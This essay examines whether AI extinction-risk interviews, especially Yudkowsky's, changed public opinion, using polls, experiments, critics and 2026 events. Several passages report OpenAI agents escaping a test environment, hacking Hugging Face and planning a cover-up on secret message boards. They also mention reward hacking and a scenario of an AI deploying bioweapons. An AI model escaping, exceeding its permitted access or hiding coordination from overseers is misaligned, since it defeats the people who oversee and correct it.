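In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested some critics' claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from things AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation. The claim would seem to apply well to a three-hour interview about extinction.

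Researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, on one topic: AI as an existential threat, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Reading five headlines about existential risk from AI made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is modest, but the headlines take very little time to read.

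Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in all groups still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

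This is the strongest evidence in the area, because the groups were large and random and the researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand. It counts against the idea that an individual has a fixed supply of worry. But editors and governments have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulation and what institutions choose to discuss. If Klein spends an hour with Yudkowsky, he can't use that hour to interview an expert on biased hiring software, even if his listeners remain just as worried about biased hiring.

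*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' case into separate claims. One is that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment in AI. If so, such talk could do harm without changing how worried anyone is. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to interest and investment in AI, which in turn made people worry about extinction.

Campaigners may not have to choose between current harms and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and only then turning to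 future catastrophes. According to Engagious, this order works with both sexes and both political sides, though focus groups can't be used to estimate how many Americans would agree. Yudkowsky did almost the reverse on Bankless, where he dismissed the danger of the chatbot people knew and soon moved on to human extinction.

### What the polls can detect

In July 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed that May. It said that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, and it put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Seventy percent agreed, Kestin and Soares report. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed. At Soares's Harvard event in 2026, 93 percent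 agreed before he started speaking. We can learn much more from these figures about who answered than about how opinion changed over the three years.

Other poll questions from the period were broader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity, and another in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause in AI development. Someone worried about unemployment or fake news could say yes to both without having thought about extinction.

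Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to "list three events, in order of probability" that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", without suggesting any answers. It counts robots and computers as mentions of AI, but not "technology" alone. In a recent round, 24 percent of 300 people mentioned AI. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

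When a pollster brought it up, 70 percent of respondents agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a priority, but only 24 percent thought of it themselves. Neither question tested whether they could explain why it might happen.

A national poll would also be unlikely to detect the direct effect of even a very successful interview. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If each of the 1.8 million views of Fridman's interview had come from a different American adult, and all of them had changed their minds, national opinion would have moved by about 0.7 percentage points. At the Observatory's rate of 22 percent, it would have moved by 0.15 points. The margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three points. Hinton's interview has five times as many views, but many of its viewers live outside the United States, and some must have been worried already.

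Interviews could have a larger indirect effect, through journalists, politicians and friends who pass the argument on. Polls can't separate this effect from those of other events at the time. ChatGPT came out three months before the Bankless interview, and also before the Observatory's first survey. The open letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and Fridman's interview all appeared within about ten days in March 2023. Hinton left Google that spring, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. By the time YouGov asked its question in July, a voter could have picked up the idea from any of these or from news coverage of them.

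The same thing happened later. Hinton's big interview came out in June 2025, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September, with interviews to promote it. In the summer of 2026, people could read about an AI system that had broken out of its test environment. If concern rose that year, the breakout could have caused the rise directly. People already worried by the breakout could also have looked for interviews, adding to their audience.

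### An experiment on the interviews themselves

Researchers could separate the effect of an interview from that of the news by randomly assigning people to watch it. They might recruit people who had never heard Yudkowsky and ask for their p(doom) and their reasons. One group would then watch the Fridman episode, another would hear Bradford's 39 minutes, and a third would watch an equally long interview about something else. The news would affect all three groups alike, so any difference would come from what they had watched or heard.

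The study wouldn't need to be enormous. If people's estimates typically vary by about 30 points around the average, the researchers would need about 565 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that hourly rate, paying one group to watch Yudkowsky and another to watch the unrelated interview would cost about $62,000, roughly half of what 80,000 Hours spent on a single video.

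Paying people to watch all three hours would show how the full interview can affect them. At home, most people would stop early, and those who kept watching would tend to be the ones who already found it convincing. The researchers could also send a link to a random group and let them watch as much as they liked. They would have to count everyone who received the link, even those who never opened it. If only half the group watched, the average effect would be half as large, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

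They should question everyone again after a month or two, testing whether people understood the argument as well as whether they are worried. Someone who understood it should be able to explain why good behaviour by today's chatbots might not reassure Yudkowsky, and how Hanson would reply. The researchers could also make a version of Patel's interview without his objections. If viewers of the full version understood the argument better but were less convinced by it, a guest who wanted agreement would have a reason to avoid hosts like Patel.

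To study the indirect effects, researchers would need to randomise places instead of people. They could pay YouTube to promote an interview heavily in a random half of a group of similar cities, then ask residents of all the cities the Observatory's open question, whether or not they had seen the video. This would still miss any effect on national law, because a law proposed by a senator who heard the interview would apply in every city if it passed.

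## How did the interviews change the way the field is seen?

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 14.4 percent. Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95 percent. Alignment researchers also disagree with one another. Pope says about 5 percent, and Irving said in October 2026 that he would put it at 50 percent if somebody builds superintelligence.

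Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that his view wasn't the consensus. But his interviews on Bankless and Fridman's show ran for nearly five hours in all, and a listener who heard only those two never heard anyone else explain what the rest of the field thinks.

### How p(doom) became a public number

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a programmer's comment on LessWrong in 2009. Until 2023, the term was used mostly by the forum's readers and AI researchers. That July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) introduced it to Australians as a question that AI experts had lately been asking each other. The article gave this wider audience a definition of doom, generally a "sophisticated and hostile AI", without including Yudkowsky's denial on Bankless that the AI would be hostile.

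In December 2023 the *New York Times* called p(doom) a "grim new A.I. metric". The following year, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label after the term.

Interviewers helped make "What's your p(doom)?" a routine question. The researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud each gave 85 percent on Shapira's show. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0 to 10 percent on Lenny's Podcast, and Fridman offered his own 10 percent while interviewing Google's chief executive. A host can get a p(doom) in one question and put it in the title, but listeners can't tell from the number alone what counts as doom, by when, or on what assumptions. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 percent after considering what other people thought, so he could honestly give either figure.

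Within days of his Bankless interview in April 2023, Paul Christiano wrote a post that separated his estimates. He gave roughly 20 percent to human extinction and roughly 20 percent to an AI takeover, two outcomes that partly overlap. He gave about 50 percent to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. On 3 May *The Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano had invented a key technique behind ChatGPT but had not created it, and the 50 percent included futures in which most people survive.

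The word "doomer" spread at about the same time, with an even looser meaning. In April 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gave Sam Altman as its first example of "AI panic marketing", although he was running the company that made ChatGPT. Marantz (2024) visited the scene around Katja Grace for *The New Yorker*. *O.K., DOOMER* began with the air purifiers and stored food in her apartment, and introduced Yudkowsky as a man with "a petulant demeanor, and a p(doom) of ninety-nine per cent". By then the label covered both Grace, who asks other researchers for their estimates, and Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of doom. An essay on a website of the US Social Science Research Council later divided people into "AI optimists" and "doomers", which leaves no obvious place for someone who puts the chance of doom at 5 percent.

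The interviews can't explain all of this change, because GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all made news within a few months of each other in 2023. Those events gave editors reason to commission articles on p(doom) even if they had never heard of Bankless. A week after the statement, Mike Laws of the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how to cover it. The introduction to their interview suggested that journalists might have to get used to treating AI as an existential question, simply because experts were now debating it.

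### Is it a faith?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all work, and critics tell them that they will help to destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they can't find a standard argument to answer. The AI safety community has no single text that unites it, they write, but it does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. They therefore reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a canonical case. Their main objection goes like this:

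1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AIs alien drives.
2. If the theory is any good, it should predict something about the AIs we already have.
3. Millions of people use those AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. The failures that the book's online appendix lists, such as cheating, flattery and praise of Hitler, are all things that humans do.
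4. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because many different goals could produce it. But many goals could also lead a colleague to bring home-made cookies to the office, and nobody assumes that they are poisoned.
5. Since nothing an AI does before the disaster seems to count against the theory, nobody can test it.

The three founders call this method closer to theology than to science because it consists of long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist, uses parables in place of definitions, and ends in a choice between salvation and extinction. They also say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders without answering them.

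The cookie example is the weakest part of their case. We trust a colleague partly because we are people ourselves and know a lot about people, but how closely an AI resembles us is the point in dispute. The complaint about testing, which Patel had already raised with Yudkowsky, is much stronger.

Events since then have supported both sides. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that they planned the attack and a cover-up on secret message boards. After that, "rarely, if ever" seems too reassuring. But Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, in which a system maximizes its score instead of doing what its makers intended, among the dangers they took seriously, and the attack looks like a case of it. Nobody has shown that the agents had goals as strange as those Yudkowsky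 describes.

The lack of a standard text makes it hard to say exactly what the argument is, and it helps explain why an unscripted podcast came to stand in for the written case. It also makes the field less like a church, which usually has a creed. Christiano, Irving and Yudkowsky haven't agreed on one because they disagree about how likely disaster is and how it would happen.

Other critics focus more on the people making the argument than on the argument itself. Ed Zitron, who hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, devoted a 2026 episode to the view that the doomers are a quasi-religious movement. His guests were Adam Becker, who has written a book on Silicon Valley's dreams of technological salvation, and the computer scientist Cal Newport. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, an "eschatological movement" awaiting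 a machine god. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, recounts the community's abuses and its dabbling in race science, and says this history matters because the community's alumni now want the public to trust them on AI.

All of this affects how much weight to give the warnings of people who can't show their evidence, though it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. If twenty people learned an argument on the same forum and go to the same parties, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of twenty people who reached it separately. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such a small world, in which Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married. Yudkowsky had recommended both of them, among others, on Bankless for a second opinion.

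Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* is roughly fair. Its writer, who normally covers American politics, finds much of the movement's popular philosophy absurd and is uneasy that so many doomers come from it, but adds that this doesn't show AI is fine. The objection that doomers come from the same movement is also weak against Hinton, whose knowledge of neural networks came from decades of building them rather than from Yudkowsky.

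The comedian Adam Conover interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor for 77 minutes in Factually!'s *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026). Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them. They also distinguish ability from power, since a brilliant system still needs money, access and permission to do much in the world, and people can withhold these. They would rather limit what AIs may do and make society better at absorbing damage than try to stop the technology.

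Narayanan and Kapoor's challenge to the extinction argument is better than the comparison with religion, because evidence can decide it. If businesses take decades to hand over important work to AI, people will have many chances to notice trouble. The weak point is the assumption that AI will act only where businesses permit it, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face had no permission. But breaking into a company's computers is far from defeating humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly ask how AI would get from one to the other.

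### Who should do the talking?

*Decoding the Gurus*, a podcast hosted by an anthropologist and a psychologist, devoted an episode to Yudkowsky. According to one listener, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the hosts thought it a bad sign that he listed so many fields he claimed to know about, and that he resembled Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The listener replied that other people's failed predictions of the end of the world don't prove this one false. Another member, who was less sympathetic, said that people have little time to investigate apocalypses and will understandably stop if they look closely at a leading advocate and find talk of diamond bacteria. He wanted the field to choose better arguments and better spokespeople.

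A LessWrong reader with similar doubts tried explaining the danger to his father by describing misaligned goals and the limits of current methods. His father concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but wouldn't end the world. The son realized he had left out the main point, that the AI itself might have the wrong goals even if nobody meant any harm. It helped when he compared this to building a highway over an anthill, where the builders are indifferent to the ants but don't hate them. He concluded that an analogy works when it supports a precise idea, and that Yudkowsky had often used analogies in place of the idea.

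One person agreed with critics that Yudkowsky's early appearances were often counterproductive, but thought the critics underrated how hard the subject is to explain. He had studied it for over a year and still couldn't explain it to friends in his university's IT faculty. He also thought Yudkowsky had improved with practice, and cited an interview with the podcaster Robinson Erhardt.

Some researchers object to having any spokesman. In a LessWrong discussion of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader complained that he wrote as if there were a single doomer movement. The complaint is fair, but an audience can't learn about the other views unless the people who hold them also go on popular shows. MIRI had hoped to find a spokesman besides Yudkowsky, and Soares has since taken on much of the work.

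Speakers who don't talk like Yudkowsky have also been criticized for their manner. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on social media that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thought Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact about his colleagues' hobbies. Wennerberg had the opposite complaint about the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris gave a chance of about 20 percent that within a year AI would have disrupted ordinary life, perhaps by killing or enslaving people, but Wennerberg thought he had buried this under dry qualifications. Wennerberg concluded that both men had failed to make themselves understood.

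Caution hasn't protected researchers from the stereotype either. AI Impacts raised the subject soberly, surveying 2,778 people and reporting a median of 5 percent, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted researchers who suspected the survey of an alarmist bias. The magazine also noted that some of the survey's money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and that the magazine said has a "doom-laden outlook" on AI.

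Defenders of bluntness can also point to the book whose title states its conclusion. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that it was an instant bestseller. They say it won praise from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They chose the most favourable reactions, and the publisher's publicity makes it hard to isolate the effect of candour. Still, Congressman Brad Sherman held the book up in the Capitol in January 2026, six months before the hack, so the summer's events can't explain his interest.

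On this evidence, the critics are right that Yudkowsky's speaking habits lost him listeners he could have kept, but they haven't shown that a gentler message would have reached more people. The son who used the anthill took one sentence to tell his father the same alarming thing that Yudkowsky tells everyone.

### Did interviews bring people into the field?

Michaël Trazzi says he has met quite a few people who discovered AI safety through his podcast, *The Inside View*. Some worked at AI safety organisations, and others were in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Rob Miles's videos had a similar effect on a few of the people Abramovitch asked.

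These are real careers, in a field small enough for a few good recruits to matter. But Trazzi hears from people who liked his show, and those whom an interview put off the subject are unlikely to tell him. A machine learning student who heard the "last winds" remark on Bankless and decided that alignment was for cranks wouldn't appear in any count. Trazzi also interviews many researchers, including Hubinger, so his listeners didn't need to see one man as the voice of the field. His experience is better evidence for specialist interviews than for the two famous ones.

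Nobody seems to have counted the people who took up alignment because of interviews on Bankless or Fridman's podcast. Some of today's best-known advocates found the subject in other ways, such as Shapira, who found it through Yudkowsky's blog. Training programmes could ask every applicant where they first came across the problem, which would at least show how interviews compare with essays, courses and friends.

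### Autumn 2026

According to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr relayed in Greek in September 2026, the doomers seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, as public attention moved to how AI would affect the economy. Then OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in late July, and other developers soon admitted to similar incidents.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his 10 percent figure in a reply to Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the next day that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views and that millions of people had just learned AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

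If millions of people first learned of this in September 2026, they hadn't learned of it from the previous three and a half years of podcasts. Coxon's post had about 60 times as many views as Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky. That comparison overstates Coxon's audience, since X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, but even a hundredth of his total would be a large audience. Duncan likewise told readers who had only recently begun to worry about AI that a resignation letter was probably the cause.

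Coxon also had an advantage over Yudkowsky because he was leaving a well-paid job at a company that builds these systems, and one of its senior scientists publicly agreed with him. Radio Open Source's *AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gave a similar reason for its interest, saying that attention must be paid now that the "masters of the craft" were arguing about extinction. The host took the danger seriously, but the guest, Arizona State University professor Ben Hurlbut, criticized the people warning about it and found "a juvenility of moral imagination" at the heart of the matter.

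Christiano's changing views show how far the centre of the field has moved. On Bankless in 2023, he gave the calmer second opinion. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and wrote that, without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently. By November he saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who fear extinction, but reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

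A report from METR caused much of the alarm that month. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI was progressing there very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI itself was helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published fuller data on its own models and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Christiano and Cotra were arguing over measurements that didn't exist when Yudkowsky went on Bankless.

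The doomer stereotype has survived all this, though people now apply it differently. A *New York Times* essay that September, quoted in Romanian in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, said that a lone outsider who predicts the end of the world looks mad. Executives who make the same prediction seem to be selling something. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, Axios found that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accused the executives of drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons while they grew rich. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blamed the press for focusing on doomsday when, in Bode's view, the real scandal was that American regulators no longer worked.

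Politicians have joined in, including Trump, who attacked effective altruism by name in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from inside the field in *AI #189*, saw a "preference cascade", with people who had kept their worries private speaking up because others had. He thought opponents were trying to stop it by attacking anyone connected with AI safety. At a book talk that autumn, Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with campaigners against extinction, and the audience laughed.

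In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker tries to separate the field from its reputation by distinguishing AI safety from AI doom and rejecting the second. Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, had challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and wrote this very long essay instead. His distinction would suit many researchers who want safer systems but think extinction is unlikely. But Mother Jones observes that a circle of nonprofits worried mainly about extinction has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety", so an engineer who works on biased or unreliable software may now have to explain that she isn't a doomer.

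Pinker and Wennerberg, writing within two weeks of each other, both used the same passage to show readers what doomers believe. In it, an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The passage comes from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and Kokotajlo published with colleagues in April 2025. Kokotajlo has discussed the scenario in several long interviews, but both critics quoted the text rather than the interviews.
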